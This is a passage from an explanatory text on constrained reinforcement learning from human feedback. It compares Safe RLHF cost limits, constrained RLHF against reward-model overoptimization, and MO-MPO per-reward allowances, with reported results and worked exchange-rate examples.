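|---|---|---|
| Average at most 0 | A zero | No change |
| Average at most −3 | A zero and a unit | Same as a limit of −1 before |
| At most 5% of answers above 0 | A zero | No change |

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round, so the limit of −3 may not have been equally strict in the second and third rounds. The last limit in the table also prevents very safe answers from making up for unsafe ones. It would fit a team's intentions better, but it ignores how harmful the unsafe answers are.

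#### Results and later versions

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model that often complied with harmful requests. Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Judging by the human ratings, people would prefer the final model's answers to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. These improvements can't all be due to the limit, because each round also used new comparisons, and later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers.

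A more direct test compared the first round with training on r − ν·c, using seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, the extreme values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even ν = 1 and ν = 2 did worse than the changing multiplier. In theory, when there is a KL penalty, a fixed weight equal to the final λ has the same optimal policy, so the changing multiplier's advantage must come from finding a weight between the tested ones or from changing the weight as the policy learns. Without a KL penalty, a fixed weight may not be enough. At λ = 4.29, B and C tie, so always giving B scores as well as any mixture of the two, but its harmlessness of 1.2 is below the required 1.5.

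Safety labels alone were not enough either. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than when the cost model also learned from comparisons.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the cost limit to direct preference optimisation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that also take images, with the same rule for updating λ. Safe RLHF and Safe RLHF-V both divide the training loss by 1 + λ, so the weights on reward and cost always sum to one and a large λ doesn't outweigh the KL penalty.

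*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier. In general, a fixed penalty for violating a limit works only if it is at least as large as the multiplier would have been. For a minimum harmlessness of 1.5 on the car question, the penalty must be at least 4.29 helpfulness points per point of shortfall, so the team again needs to know something about the exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness.

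*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and trades reward against cost during generation. It also describes two methods that change the limit. HC-RLHF requires the policy to be safe with high confidence, which guards against errors in estimating the average cost from a sample. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. In its simplest form, a constraint of this kind requires the policy to exceed any given cost level no more often than a comparison policy does. Any increasing transformation of the costs leaves this condition unchanged, so the costs need no fixed zero or unit, but the team has to choose the comparison policy.

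### Limits where a reward stops being reliable

A limit can also stop training from pushing a reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the term "proxy point" for the reward score beyond which higher scores go with worse answers. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text measures in place of human judgement.

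They first trained on each reward alone to see where quality peaked. The two rewards are correlated, so they then fitted a surface to the results and found the best pair of levels, which differed from the two separate peaks. The method that did best keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while holding both rewards at these levels:

minimise KL(π‖π₀) subject to E[r₁] = θ₁ and E[r₂] = θ₂.

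Each reward has a multiplier that rises when the reward is too low and falls when it is too high, going below zero if necessary. The team doesn't have to specify how much one reward is worth relative to the other.

This method scored higher than a weighted sum that used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. Moskovitz and colleagues used the same number of runs to find the proxy points. The method also remained more stable when they trained three times as long. Setting the levels 10% too low or too high gave worse results, so the method needs fairly accurate limits.

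The limits are in each reward's own units, but this does little harm because the team finds them by measurement. Tripling a reward moves its quality peak to three times the old level. The rule for combining the rewards is more sensitive to scale. In the version with minimum levels, Moskovitz and colleagues keep each reward's weight between 0 and 1 for stability and give the KL term a weight of 2 minus the sum of the two. When one limit is met and its reward's weight has fallen to 0, the other reward's weight can therefore at most equal the KL term's. Dividing that other reward's scores by 10 would cut its maximum influence to a tenth, unless the training also normalised the advantages.

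The main drawback is the need for a trustworthy measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the number of runs by adjusting the limits during a single run, but they still had to check quality repeatedly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the approach as a baseline with one learned reward model. It estimated the proxy point several times and took the most conservative value, which is safer but may give up some real improvement.

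### Limits on each reward's influence

Abdolmaleki and colleagues limit how far each reward can move the policy, instead of limiting the reward. Their method, MO-MPO, was designed for robots. Applied to answers, each step first finds a separate target distribution for every reward k,

qₖ(y) ∝ π(y)·exp(rₖ(y)/ηₖ),

where π is the current policy. The method sets ηₖ so that the KL divergence of qₖ from π equals an allowance εₖ, averaged over prompts. It then trains the policy to imitate all the targets at once. If someone multiplies a reward by 20, ηₖ also becomes 20 times as large and qₖ stays the same. A constant added to the reward on one prompt cancels too.

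MO-MPO still sets an exchange rate. When the allowances are small, ηₖ is close to sₖ/√(2εₖ), where sₖ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. One point of harmlessness is then worth about

λ = (s₁/s₂)·√(ε₂/ε₁)

points of helpfulness. With equal allowances and equal starting probabilities, the first step on the car question uses λ = 3.8, the same as dividing by standard deviations. Giving harmlessness four times the allowance doubles λ to 7.6, at which C is the best answer. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe the method as a form of adaptive normalisation that also allows unequal preferences. Each ηₖ applies to a whole batch of prompts, so a prompt with tiny harmlessness gaps, like the pancake recipes, doesn't get them stretched to full size.

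In a test with three actions and two rewards, multiplying the first reward by 20 made policies trained on a weighted sum switch to the action that was best for that reward, even when the weights favoured the second reward. Policies trained with MO-MPO didn't change.

In a harder test, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run while using little energy. They then made the energy penalty ten times as large, moved the reference point to match, and retrained the policies.

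| Hypervolume | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | 5.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Penalty multiplied by 10 | 26 million | 69 million |

If the change of units had not affected training, both hypervolumes would have grown tenfold. The weighted sum's hypervolume reached only about half that size, because its policies no longer ran well, while MO-MPO's grew slightly more than tenfold. The methods were closer when the units were less of a problem. They tied on a robot-hand task with three compatible rewards on similar scales. On a task of imitating human movement, the weighted sum had the larger hypervolume, though Abdolmaleki and colleagues thought MO-MPO's movements looked more natural.

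MO-MPO uses allowances rather than limits on the rewards because a designer often can't say in advance how much effort a robot will need for a task. This is a good reason for robots and for qualities such as style, but a weaker one for serious harms, where a team may know what it will accept. An allowance controls how much the harmlessness reward influences the policy at each step, but it doesn't set how harmless the finished policy must be. Because MO-MPO recalculates η as the policy changes, a reward on which nearly all answers already do well keeps its full allowance, just as it keeps its full influence under running normalisation.
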